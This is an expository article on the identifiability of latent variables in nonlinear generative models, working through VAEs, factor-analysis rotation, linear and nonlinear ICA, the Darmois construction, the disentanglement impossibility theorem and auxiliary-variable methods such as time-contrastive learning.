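# Identifiability of latent variables in nonlinear models, and what it means for reading latent codes

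## Latent variables and what it means to recover them

A latent variable is an unmeasured quantity that, according to some model, helped produce the measured data. For example, psychologists explain test scores by a few abilities, and biologists explain the activity of thousands of genes by a few cellular processes. In the oldest models of this kind, each measurement is a weighted sum of the latent variables. Over the past decade or so, many researchers have replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can represent far more complicated relationships.

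Latent variables are identifiable if an unlimited amount of data would determine them. Identifiability matters to anyone who trains such a network and wants to claim that one number in its output measures something in particular, such as the size of an object or the activity of a pathway.

Suppose a fixed camera photographs a cup on a table. Three things change from picture to picture: the distance of the cup from the camera, the brightness of the lamp and the colour of its light. Write them as a vector $z = (z_1, z_2, z_3)$. The photograph is a much longer vector $x$ of pixel values. The optics turn $z$ into $x$ through some function $f$, the mixing function, and the sensor adds a little noise $\varepsilon$:

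$$x = f(z) + \varepsilon$$

Someone who has only the photographs knows neither $f$ nor $z$. The model also needs a prior $p(z)$, which describes how often each combination of distance and lighting occurs. The mixing function and the prior together are the model's parameters, $\theta$. They determine the distribution $p_\theta(x)$ of photographs produced by drawing $z$ from the prior, applying $f$ and adding noise. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, use the same equation for gene data, where $x$ holds expression levels and each entry of $z$ represents a biological process.

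Most of the theory assumes that $f$ is injective, meaning that two different settings of cup and lamp never give the same noiseless picture. Otherwise there would be no single setting to recover. With noise, even a person who knew $f$ perfectly could infer only a distribution over $z$ for each photograph. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) shows that, under a mild assumption about the noise, identifiability can be reduced to the noiseless case $x = f(z)$, which most of the arguments below use.

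### The variational autoencoder

The usual way to fit such a model with neural networks is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. It has two networks, a decoder and an encoder. The decoder, which stands in for $f$, takes a value of $z$ and outputs a distribution $p_\theta(x \mid z)$ over observations. The encoder takes an observation $x$ and outputs a distribution $q_\phi(z \mid x)$ over the values of $z$ that could have produced it, usually a Gaussian with one mean and one variance per entry. Here the vector of means is the code of $x$, and each of its entries is a component. The standard prior is a Gaussian with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, written $\mathcal N(0, I)$.

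Ideally one would choose the parameters that make the observed data most probable. That requires an integral over all values of $z$, which is out of reach for a neural decoder, so training maximises a lower bound instead:

$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb E_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is large when the decoder can rebuild a photograph from the encoder's output. In the second term, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. This term penalises an encoder whose output strays from the prior. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that without it, the model could place every input in its own narrow, distant region and still reconstruct well. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is also a KL divergence, between the encoder's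 distribution and the true posterior $p_\theta(z \mid x)$. It is zero when the two distributions are equal, which means the encoder exactly inverts the decoder in the probabilistic sense.

The true distance of the cup appears nowhere in this objective.

### Identifiability, exactly and up to a class of transformations

The textbook definition concerns parameters. A model is identifiable if

$$p_{\theta_1}(x) = p_{\theta_2}(x)\ \text{for all } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta_1 = \theta_2 .$$

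Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate identifiability with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough flips reveal it, so the model is identifiable. A computer could instead simulate the coin by drawing a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reporting heads when the number is positive. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2, so no number of flips can distinguish these two settings.

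Exact identifiability is more than neural latent-variable models can usually offer. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, therefore use a relaxed definition, in which equal data distributions imply only that the two parameter settings are equivalent in some stated sense. The sense is easiest to see through the latent variables. Suppose two models, with mixing functions $f$ and $f'$, give the same distribution of photographs. One photograph $x$ then has the latent value $z = f^{-1}(x)$ in the first model and $z' = f'^{-1}(x)$ in the second, so that

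$$z' = h(z), \qquad h = f'^{-1}\circ f .$$

The model is identifiable up to a class of transformations if every $h$ that can arise in this way belongs to the class. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that an $h$ arises exactly when it both links two mixing functions that the model allows and carries one allowed prior into another. A theorist who wants fewer possible $h$ must therefore restrict the mixing functions, the priors, or both.

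What $h$ connects depends on what the two models are. If both come from training the same network twice, $h$ relates one code to another, and a small class means that retraining gives essentially the same code. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call this statistical identifiability. If one of the two is the process that really generated the data, $h$ relates the code to the true latent variables, and the property is structural identifiability. (Moran and Aragam use "statistical identifiability" differently, to separate recovery of the factors from recovery of the causal graph among them.)

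The following classes recur in the literature. Here $\hat z$ is the code, $\pi$ is an unknown reordering, and the cup is the example.

| Class | Relation of code to latent variables | What it means for the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\hat z = z$ | The first component is the distance, on the model's own scale |
| Permutation and scaling | $\hat z_i = c_i\, z_{\pi(i)}$, with $c_i \neq 0$ | Some component is proportional to the distance, perhaps with the sign reversed |
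| Permutation and componentwise function | $\hat z_i = h_i(z_{\pi(i)})$, with $h_i$ invertible | Some component depends on the distance alone, on a scale that may be stretched or warped |
| Block | $\hat z_B = h_B(z_B)$ for a group $B$, with $h_B$ invertible | Two components jointly carry brightness and colour, mixed in any way, and contain nothing about the distance |
| Linear or affine | $\hat z = Mz + b$, with $M$ an invertible matrix ($b = 0$ if linear) | Every component may be a weighted sum of distance, brightness and colour |

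Moran and Aragam take "disentangled" to mean recovered up to permutation and a componentwise function. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) treats this as the simplest and most interpretable case, and treats block recovery, which finds modules instead of single variables, as a weaker fallback. Block recovery goes back to *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), which requires the recovered group to contain all the information about the true group and nothing else.

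The table is ordered only roughly from strongest to weakest. Each of the first four classes contains the one before it, but a linear indeterminacy doesn't fit this order. It rules out warping, which a componentwise function allows, but permits mixing between any two latent variables, which a componentwise function forbids. Mixing is usually the worse of the two for someone who wants to read single components. It does no harm if the code is only fed into a linear predictor, because the predictor can absorb the matrix into its weights.

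Nearly every identifiability result leaves the order and signs of the latent variables undetermined, because both are arbitrary. Nelson and colleagues point out, for example, that there is no sensible way to decide whether a horizontal position should count up from left to right or from right to left.

### The rotation problem

The trouble starts well before neural networks. Classical factor analysis is the linear version of the model, $x = Az + \varepsilon$, with a matrix $A$ in place of $f$ and the prior $\mathcal N(0, I)$. Take two latent variables and rotate them by an angle $\alpha$:

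$$R = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha\\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha\end{pmatrix}, \qquad z' = Rz, \qquad A' = AR^{\top}.$$

Since $R^\top R = I$, we get $A'z' = AR^\top R z = Az$, so the observations do not change. The prior does not change either, because the density of $\mathcal N(0, I)$ at a point depends only on the point's distance from the origin, which rotation preserves. So for every angle, $(A', z')$ is as good a model as $(A, z)$.

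With numbers, let the first measurement be $x_1 = 2z_1$ and the second $x_2 = z_2$, and ignore the noise. Rotating by 45 degrees gives

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A' = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 2\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices imply that $x_1$ has variance 4, $x_2$ has variance 1 and the two are uncorrelated. For Gaussian data with mean zero, these values determine the whole distribution. But the observation $x = (2, 1)$ has the latent values $(1, 1)$ under the first model and roughly $(0, 1.41)$ under the second. An analyst using the first model would report that both factors are present at equal strength, while one using the second would report that the first factor is at its average. The matrix cannot be recovered from the distribution because two variances and one covariance are too few to determine its four entries.

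An ordinary VAE has the same problem. Its prior is the same round Gaussian, and a flexible decoder can undo any rotation in its first layer and then compute the same output as before. Khemakhem and colleagues use this case to show that the standard model is unidentifiable. Rotation is the mildest of its indeterminacies, since a nonlinear decoder can also undo much stranger transformations.

### How non-Gaussian variables remove the rotation

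Linear independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the matrix but changes the prior, assuming that the latent variables are independent and that at most one is Gaussian. The standard example is two people talking in a room with two microphones, each of which records a different weighted sum of the voices.

For example, two independent variables that are each uniform over the same interval centered at zero fill a square evenly. If the square is rotated by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are dependent, because when one takes its largest possible value, the other must be zero. This violates the model's assumption of independence, so the rotation is no longer an alternative explanation. A rotation by 90 degrees is still possible because it maps the square onto itself, so the variables can be recovered only up to exchanging them and flipping their signs.

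The general argument is short in two dimensions. This is a special case of the proof that Hyvärinen and colleagues give for any number of variables. First rescale and decorrelate the data, after which only a rotation (and possibly a reflection, which flips a sign) is unknown. Let $z_1, z_2$ be independent with smooth log-densities $g_1, g_2$, and suppose that the rotated variables $y = Rz$ are independent too. Rotation does not change volumes, so the log-density of $y$ is

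$$g_1(y_1\cos\alpha + y_2\sin\alpha) + g_2(-y_1\sin\alpha + y_2\cos\alpha).$$

If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent, this must split into a function of $y_1$ plus a function of $y_2$, and its mixed second derivative must be zero everywhere:

$$\sin\alpha\,\cos\alpha\,\big[g_1''(z_1) - g_2''(z_2)\big] = 0 \quad\text{for all } z_1, z_2 .$$

There are two ways out. Either $\sin\alpha\cos\alpha = 0$, so the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees and the rotation merely swaps variables or flips signs. Or $g_1''(z_1)$ equals $g_2''(z_2)$ for every pair of values, which forces both to be the same constant. A log-density with constant second derivative is quadratic, and that is a Gaussian. One non-Gaussian variable out of the two is enough to close off this escape. (The uniform distribution is not smooth, but an older theorem by Darmois and Skitovich, from the 1950s, covers it.)

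The scale of each latent variable is also undetermined, because doubling the variable and halving the matching column of $A$ leaves the data unchanged. Practitioners set every variance to 1 by convention, which hides the ambiguity but doesn't resolve it. Xi and Bloem-Reddy explain that factor analysis avoids this ambiguity because it fixes the prior in advance, and a doubled variable would no longer follow that prior. ICA lets the prior vary over all independent non-Gaussian distributions.

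So linear ICA identifies the latent variables up to order, sign and scale (the second row of the table). This result does not hold for a general nonlinear $f$, where independence alone does not determine the latent variables, so Khemakhem and colleagues add an auxiliary variable in their identifiable VAE (iVAE).

### What a good fit leaves open

The two factor models above assign the same probability to every possible dataset, so we can't distinguish them by their fit to training or held-out data, or by the samples they generate. The same problem arises in any latent-variable model. For any invertible transformation $m$, replacing $z$ by $m(z)$ and $f$ by $f \circ m^{-1}$ leaves the distribution of $x$ unchanged but can change the code arbitrarily. Only the restrictions on $f$ and on the prior can exclude a given $m$. A VAE may therefore reconstruct photographs flawlessly and generate convincing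 new ones even if each component of its code mixes distance with lighting. Moran and Aragam distinguish generation from understanding, and observe that generation has advanced remarkably without understanding. Khemakhem and colleagues write that in a fitted VAE the distribution over $x$ is meaningful, but the other learned distributions are in general "quite meaningless".

Training a VAE maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, and the gap between the bound and the true likelihood can differ between two models whose likelihoods are equal. An encoder restricted to Gaussians with uncorrelated entries can match the posterior better for some rotations of the latent variables than for others, and training may then favour those rotations. But this preference comes from the user's choice of encoder. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the probabilistic model,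 not of any method of estimating it.

A proof that a model is identifiable doesn't show that a finite sample is enough to recover its latent variables. The definition assumes that two distributions are exactly equal, which no finite sample can establish, so Xi and Bloem-Reddy call identifiability an asymptotic property. Identifiability is also a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't measure how difficult estimation is. In the ICA proof, if the latent variables are only slightly non-Gaussian, the bracket is nearly zero at every angle. The model is still identifiable, but finding the right rotation may take a very large sample.

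The other condition is that the model contains the true process. Kingma and Welling (2019) note in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* that a model is almost always wrong to some degree. Linear ICA will return components from the photographs of the cup, quite possibly the same ones on every run. But the cup's apparent size doesn't change linearly with distance, so the mixing is not linear, and the theorem gives no reason to think that any of the components is the distance. According to Xi and Bloem-Reddy, treating a proof as a guarantee about the real cup requires believing both that the latent variables exist and that the model contains the distribution that generated the data.

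## Proofs that independence alone does not fix the latent variables

Linear ICA succeeds because weighted sums of independent non-Gaussian variables are no longer independent, unless the weights merely reorder or rescale them. One might hope that the same holds for a curved mixing function. The recipe would then be to train a flexible network $g$ until the entries of $g(x)$ are independent, and to conclude that they are the latent variables. In 1952 the French statistician Georges Darmois published a construction that defeats this recipe, as Hyvärinen and colleagues recount. (He is also the Darmois of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which supports the linear case.)

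### The Darmois construction

Take any two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ with a joint density, such as the brightness of two pixels in the photographs of the cup. They may depend on each other in any way. The aim is to compute two independent variables, $y_1$ and $y_2$, from them.

Start by replacing $x_1$ with its rank among all photographs:

$$y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1).$$

If the first pixel is darker in 30% of photographs than in this one, then $y_1 = 0.3$. This rank is uniform between 0 and 1, because 10% of photographs have a rank below 0.1, 20% below 0.2, and so on.

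Then rank $x_2$, but only against photographs with the same value of $x_1$:

$$y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

Within each of these groups $y_2$ is uniform, for the same reason as before. Its distribution is the same in every group, so $y_2$ is independent of $x_1$ and therefore of $y_1$. A change of variables gives the same result. Since $y_1$ does not depend on $x_2$, the matrix of partial derivatives is triangular, and its determinant is $p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_1, x_2)$. Dividing the density of $x$ by this determinant gives the density of $y$, which is 1 everywhere on the unit square.

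The construction does not use the true latent variables. It can also be inverted, since $y_1$ determines $x_1$, and $x_1$ and $y_2$ together determine $x_2$. Its inverse is therefore a possible mixing function, because applying it to two independent uniform numbers gives exactly the observed distribution. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) uses this inverse, paired with a uniform prior, as a counterexample to identifiability.

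A small case shows how far the result can be from the truth. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the observations be $x_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $x_2 = z_2$. If $x_1$ equals some $s \le 1$, then $x_2$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and $s$. The construction therefore gives

$$y_1 = \tfrac12 (z_1+z_2)^2, \qquad y_2 = \frac{z_2}{z_1+z_2} \qquad \text{when } z_1+z_2\le 1,$$

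and a similar pair of formulas when the sum is larger. The latent values $(0.1, 0.3)$ and $(0.2, 0.6)$ have the same $y_2$, namely 0.75, although both latent variables have doubled. An analyst who trusted independence would report that the data have two factors, roughly a total and a share. Those two are perfectly independent, but each of them mixes $z_1$ with $z_2$.

The mixing in this example is linear and the latent variables are non-Gaussian, so linear ICA would have recovered them, but only because the user had ruled out nonlinear mixing functions in advance.

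The construction also means that the first pixel always qualifies as a latent variable, since $y_1$ is a function of $x_1$ alone. If the analyst starts from the second pixel instead, then that pixel qualifies. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that one can first replace $x_1$ with some other function $h(x_1, x_2)$ of the data. The construction then produces a second variable independent of $h$, so practically any quantity computable from the data qualifies as an independent component.

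Knowing the distributions of the true latent variables does not help either. Passing a uniform variable through the inverse of any cumulative distribution function gives it the corresponding distribution. So the analyst can give $y_1$ and $y_2$ exactly the distributions of $z_1$ and $z_2$ and still have the wrong variables. This is why non-Gaussianity, which makes the linear model identifiable, does not make the nonlinear model identifiable.

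### Existence without uniqueness

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, extended the construction to any number of variables and drew out what it means for ICA. Their procedure ranks each $x_i$ among the cases that share the same values of $x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}$:

$$y_i = P(X_i \le x_i \mid X_1 = x_1, \dots, X_{i-1} = x_{i-1}).$$

It resembles Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes a list of vectors perpendicular by removing from each one its overlap with the earlier ones. The result is always uniform on the unit cube, so every random vector with a density has a representation in independent components. (Later statements of the theorem often allow "any distribution", which is slightly too generous, because no function of a single coin flip is uniform.)

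They also proved that infinitely many such representations exist if the mixing function is unrestricted, and showed how to construct whole families of them. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) restates the proof and lists three sources of this non-uniqueness. One can mix the observations linearly before starting the construction, which leads to different components at the end. One can warp each component separately, which is only the componentwise indeterminacy. One can also follow the construction with any invertible, volume-preserving map of the cube to itself, since such a map keeps a uniform distribution uniform.

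For most distributions of $x$, no matrix $W$ makes the entries of $Wx$ independent, so finding one that does is some evidence that the data are a linear mixture of independent variables. Finding a nonlinear function with independent outputs gives no such evidence, because the existence half of the result means that a flexible enough network can always achieve independence, whether or not independent variables generated the data.

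### A transformation that preserves the prior

The standard Gaussian prior of an ordinary VAE allows an especially simple counterexample. For a point $z = (z_1, z_2)$, let $r = \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}$ be its distance from the origin. Rotate the point by an angle of $\pi/2$ times $r$:

$$m(z) = \begin{pmatrix}\cos(\pi r/2) & -\sin(\pi r/2)\\ \sin(\pi r/2) & \cos(\pi r/2)\end{pmatrix} z .$$

The point $(1, 0)$ turns by 90 degrees to $(0, 1)$, $(2, 0)$ turns by 180 degrees to $(-2, 0)$, and $(4, 0)$ makes a full turn back to itself. The positive half of the first axis becomes a spiral.

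The map $m$ leaves the prior unchanged because a standard Gaussian spreads its probability evenly around each circle centred on the origin, and $m$ only rotates each circle by an angle that depends on its radius $r$. The map is also easy to invert. Rotating a point does not change $r$, so one can compute the angle from $r$ and rotate the point back.

If $f$ is the true mixing function, the decoder $f \circ m^{-1}$, which first undoes the rotation, therefore fits any dataset as well as $f$ does under the same prior. The rotation angle can be any continuous function of $r$, so there are infinitely many equally good decoders.

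A linear predictor can reverse an ordinary rotation, but the best linear predictor of $z_1$ from the two entries of $m(z)$ explains only about 32% of the variance of $z_1$. If $z_2$ stays at 0 while $z_1$ takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first entry of $m(z)$ takes the values 0, −2, 0 and 4. Someone who read that entry as the cup's distance would conclude that the cup had moved back and forth when it had only moved away.

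The same ambiguity affects the common practice of inspecting a trained model by changing one component of a code, decoding the result and looking at how the picture changes. Suppose one laboratory has fitted $f$ and another has fitted $f \circ m^{-1}$, and both start from the photograph with $z = (1, 0)$. The first laboratory adds 1 to the first component and decodes $(2, 0)$. In the second laboratory the photograph has the code $(0, 1)$, so adding 1 gives $(1, 1)$, which decodes to the picture that $f$ produces from $z \approx (0.19, -1.40)$. Apparently the same change therefore gives the two laboratories different pictures. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that two equivalent models agree on every such experiment only if a translation links their latent spaces, and with a fixed Gaussian prior that translation must be zero.

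### What the priors and the decoders both permit

Xi and Bloem-Reddy's condition on the map $h$ between two equally good models covers both these examples and the rotation problem. To state it in symbols, let $\mathcal F$ be the set of mixing functions that a model allows and $\mathcal P$ the set of priors that it allows. Each set defines a collection of transformations of latent space:

$$\mathcal A(\mathcal F) = \{\, f'^{-1}\circ f \;:\; f, f' \in \mathcal F \,\}, \qquad \mathcal A(\mathcal P) = \{\, h \;:\; h \text{ carries some } P\in\mathcal P \text{ into some } P'\in\mathcal P \,\}.$$

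The transformations that the data cannot rule out are exactly those in both collections, $\mathcal A(\mathcal F)\cap\mathcal A(\mathcal P)$.

In the noiseless case, suppose $f(z)$ and $f'(z')$ have the same distribution. Applying $f'^{-1}$ to both shows that $h(z) = f'^{-1}(f(z))$ has the same distribution as $z'$, so $h$ maps one allowed prior to another. Conversely, if $h = f'^{-1}\circ f$ maps the prior of $z$ to that of $z'$, then $f(z) = f'(h(z))$ has the same distribution as $f'(z')$, so the two models generate the same data distribution. The proof requires every function in $\mathcal F$ to be injective and to have the same image, since otherwise $f'^{-1}(f(z))$ might not exist.

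In factor analysis with as many measurements as factors, $\mathcal A(\mathcal F)$ consists of the invertible matrices. A matrix $M$ maps $\mathcal N(0, I)$ to $\mathcal N(0, MM^\top)$, which is the same prior only if $MM^\top = I$. This leaves rotations and reflections, the same ambiguity as in the rotation problem. The spiral map $m$ also preserves the Gaussian, but it is not linear, so restricting the mixing function to linear maps rules it out.

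| Model | Allowed mixing functions | Allowed priors | What the data leave undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Invertible matrices | $\mathcal N(0, I)$ only | Rotations and reflections |
| Linear ICA | Invertible matrices | Independent, non-Gaussian | Order, sign and scale |
| VAE with an unrestricted decoder | Any invertible function | $\mathcal N(0, I)$ only | Every map that preserves the Gaussian, including $m$ |
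| Nonlinear ICA | Any invertible function | Any independent distribution | Every map from one independent distribution to another, including componentwise warps |

With an unrestricted decoder, $\mathcal A(\mathcal F)$ contains every invertible transformation, so only the prior can rule any out. Fixing the prior in advance rules out most of the componentwise warps, just as it removes the scaling in factor analysis. But it is very hard to find a single prior that only the identity preserves. Xi and Bloem-Reddy note that other prior-preserving maps almost always exist, and that the Darmois construction is one way to produce them.

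### The impossibility theorem

In the late 2010s many researchers tried to obtain disentangled codes by adding a penalty to the VAE's objective that pushed the codes' components towards independence. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no such method can guarantee disentangled codes in general.

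Their theorem concerns $d > 1$ latent variables with a density that factorises, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. For any such prior there are infinitely many invertible maps $m$ for which $m(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, and for which

$$\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere.}$$

So changing any one latent variable changes every entry of $m(z)$, which means $z$ and $m(z)$ are completely entangled.

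The proof turns the prior into a Gaussian, rotates it there, and turns it back. Let $F$ apply to each latent variable its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, so that $\Phi^{-1}$ makes a uniform variable Gaussian. Then

$$m = F^{-1}\circ\Phi\circ A\circ\Phi^{-1}\circ F,$$

where $A$ is an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. Locatello and colleagues build $A$ as a reflection, $I - 2vv^\top$, and vary the unit vector $v$ to get infinitely many. All the other functions act on one variable at a time and have positive derivatives, so by the chain rule each partial derivative of $m$ is an entry of $A$ times something positive.

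Linear ICA can rule out a 45-degree rotation of a uniform square because the rotation makes the coordinates dependent. Converting both variables to Gaussians, rotating by 45 degrees and converting back avoids this dependence, and the points still fill the original square evenly. The centre $(0.5, 0.5)$ stays where it is, but $(0.9, 0.5)$ moves to about $(0.82, 0.82)$, so raising $z_1$ alone from 0.5 to 0.9 raises both new variables by the same amount.

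Suppose that some method, given only photographs, finds a code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to $z$. A second process, with latent variables $m(z)$ and a decoder that undoes $m$, would have produced the same distribution of photographs, but the code is completely entangled with respect to $m(z)$. The method cannot distinguish the two processes from the photographs, so it must fail for at least one of them. A penalty on dependence doesn't help, because the components of $m(z)$ are exactly as independent as those of $z$.

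The theorem covers only factorised priors, although Locatello and colleagues expected it to extend to others. Khemakhem and colleagues give the extension in the supplement to their iVAE paper. For a prior of any shape, the Darmois construction followed by $\Phi^{-1}$ provides a map $g$ from $z$ to independent standard Gaussians. One can then rotate by an orthogonal matrix $M$ and go back:

$$z' = g^{-1}\big(M\,g(z)\big).$$

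The new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones, including any dependence between them. A more elaborate prior, such as one with several clusters, therefore does not make the latent variables identifiable as long as the decoder is unrestricted and the same prior applies to every observation.

### What the theorems leave open

All of these results concern what one can infer from the distribution of $x$ when the mixing function may be anything. They don't show that a given network, trained on given photographs, will return the wrong variables. Locatello and colleagues themselves note that real generative processes may have structure that a well-chosen model can exploit. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they add that some models may naturally converge to the solution that disentangles the true latent variables.

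This could happen with the spiral. The decoder $f \circ m^{-1}$ has to unwind the spiral before it can draw the cup, and a small network might be unable to do both. In that case $\mathcal A(\mathcal F)$ would no longer contain $m$, and the model would be closer to being identifiable. A large network could represent both $f$ and $f \circ m^{-1}$, but training might still reach the simpler one first. No identifiability theorem covers this kind of training bias.

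But favoring simple decoders only helps if the true mixing function is simple in the same sense. If the true mixing function were $f \circ m^{-1}$, the same network would return $z$ instead of the true latents $m(z)$, and the result would fit the data equally well and look just as tidy. This is why Locatello and colleagues insist on assumptions about the data as well as the model. For a camera and a cup, geometry gives some reason to believe that the mixing function is simple in the required sense. For gene expression, it is harder to say what "simple" should mean, let alone whether a neural network's inductive bias matches it.

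Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test how often the usual VAEs have a helpful bias. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) see little reason to expect that adding penalties to a VAE solves the problem. They suggest treating a VAE as a nonlinear version of principal component analysis, a standard method for reducing the number of dimensions. On that view, the surface on which the photographs lie is meaningful, but the individual coordinates on it are not. This fits the theorems, because each transformation above moves points within latent space without changing the set of possible photographs.

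The proofs also assume that every observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Video frames break this assumption, and so do photographs labelled with the different conditions under which they were taken. For example, the latent variables might follow a Gaussian centred on the origin by day and one centred on $(1, 0)$ by night, with each photograph labelled by time of day. The spiral map $m$ preserves the first distribution but distorts the second, so it would no longer be a possible alternative.

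## Proofs that use an auxiliary variable

Suppose that the analyst of the day and night photographs knows both latent distributions, and that they are standard Gaussians except for the night centre at $(1, 0)$. The optics don't change at sunset, so a single map $h$ relates two equally good models at both times of day, and it must preserve both distributions. By the change-of-variables formula,

$$p_{\text{day}}(z) = p_{\text{day}}(h(z))\,|\det J_h(z)|, \qquad p_{\text{night}}(z) = p_{\text{night}}(h(z))\,|\det J_h(z)|,$$

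where $J_h$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $h$. Dividing the second equation by the first cancels the determinant. The ratio of the night density to the day density is $e^{z_1 - 1/2}$, which leaves $h_1(z) = z_1$. So the data determine the first latent variable exactly, and the second can then at most change its sign.

An analyst usually would not know the two distributions in advance and would have to fit them jointly with the decoder, which makes some of the alternatives possible again. But all the proofs below use the same trick of comparing densities at different values of the label, so that the terms that do not depend on the label cancel.

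### Independence given the auxiliary variable

The label in this example is an auxiliary variable, written $u$. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, gave the assumption its general form. The latent variables must be independent once $u$ is known:

$$\log p(z \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^n q_i(z_i, u).$$

Here $n$ is the number of latent variables, and $q_i$ is the log-density of the $i$-th one at a given value of $u$. The latent variables may still be dependent overall. If the cup tends to be closer and the lamp brighter at night, then distance and brightness are correlated across the whole collection. The assumption only rules out dependence between distance and brightness within the day photographs and within the night photographs.

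The auxiliary variable $u$ can be, for example, the time of a measurement, the previous measurement, a class label, the sound that accompanies an image, or the stimulus in a brain-imaging experiment. It can also be a second recording of the same scene, as in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*.

A quantity computed from $x$ itself generally does not work as the auxiliary variable $u$. If $x_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and the analyst chooses $u = x_1$, then $z_1 = u - z_2$, so the latent variables are completely dependent given $u$. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that if such a $u$ did make the model identifiable, it would contradict the Darmois construction, because $u$ adds no information to the distribution of $x$.

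### Time-contrastive and permutation-contrastive learning

*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) introduced the first method of this family, time-contrastive learning, for recordings whose statistics change over time. The method cuts the recording into segments, labels each data point with its segment number, and trains a network to predict that number from the data point alone. The network's last hidden layer outputs a vector $g(x)$, and a linear classifier gives segment $\tau$ the score $w_\tau^\top g(x) + b_\tau$. After training, the method discards the classifier and keeps $g(x)$.

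The network can beat chance only if the latent variables have different distributions in different segments. In the simplest version of the theory, the log-density of each latent variable in segment $\tau$ is

$$\lambda_i(\tau)\,T(z_i) - \log Z_i(\tau),$$

where $T$ is a fixed function, $\lambda_i(\tau)$ is a number that changes between segments, and $Z_i$ makes the density integrate to 1. With $T(z) = -z^2/2$, each latent variable is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda_i(\tau)$. The lamp, for example, might flicker strongly in some minutes and burn steadily in others.

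With unlimited data, equally long segments and a flexible enough network, the score of a segment converges to a difference of log-densities, $\log p_\tau(x) - \log p_1(x)$, if one fixes the score of the first segment at zero. Each of these log-densities contains the determinant of the derivatives of $f^{-1}$. The mixing function is the same in every segment, so the determinant cancels, and what remains is

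$$\sum_{i=1}^n \big[\lambda_i(\tau) - \lambda_i(1)\big]\,T(z_i) = w_\tau^\top g(x) + \text{a constant for each segment}.$$

There is one such equation per segment. If the numbers in square brackets form a matrix with $n$ linearly independent columns, one can solve the equations for the latent variables:

$$\big(T(z_1), \dots, T(z_n)\big)^\top = A\,g(x) + d,$$

with an invertible matrix $A$ and a constant vector $d$. The nonlinear problem has become a linear one. Hyvärinen and Morioka then apply linear ICA to $g(x)$ to find $A$. This is possible in principle because $T(z_i)$ has a largest possible value, as $-z^2/2$ does, and so can't be Gaussian.

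That last step uses linear ICA, which needs the $T(z_i)$ to be independent over the whole recording, but the model makes them independent only within each segment. According to Khemakhem and colleagues, the step is justified if the number of segments grows without limit and their distributions vary at random, an assumption that is unrealistic when there are few segments.

The analyst also recovers values of $T(z_i)$, not of $z_i$. If $T$ is a square, the analyst learns how far the lamp is from its average brightness, but not whether it is brighter or dimmer. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the sign of $z_i$ is also identifiable. The observations with $z_i = 0$ form a surface that divides the space of observations in two, so one can assign a plus to one side and a minus to the other. They concede that this may be very difficult to implement.

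A latent variable whose distribution never changes contributes a column of zeros, which violates the condition. One can then give $g$ fewer outputs, and the method recovers only the latent variables that change.

Some recordings have no drift, but successive values depend on each other. For example, the cup might slide slowly along the table, so that its distance changes little from one frame to the next. For this case, Hyvarinen and Morioka (2017), in *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources*, introduced permutation-contrastive learning, which trains a network to classify pairs of data points as neighbours in time or random pairings. They proved that the method recovers the latent variables if the dependence over time is strong enough and differs in a certain way from the dependence in a Gaussian process. For Gaussian processes, it removes only the nonlinear part of the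 mixing and leaves a linear indeterminacy.

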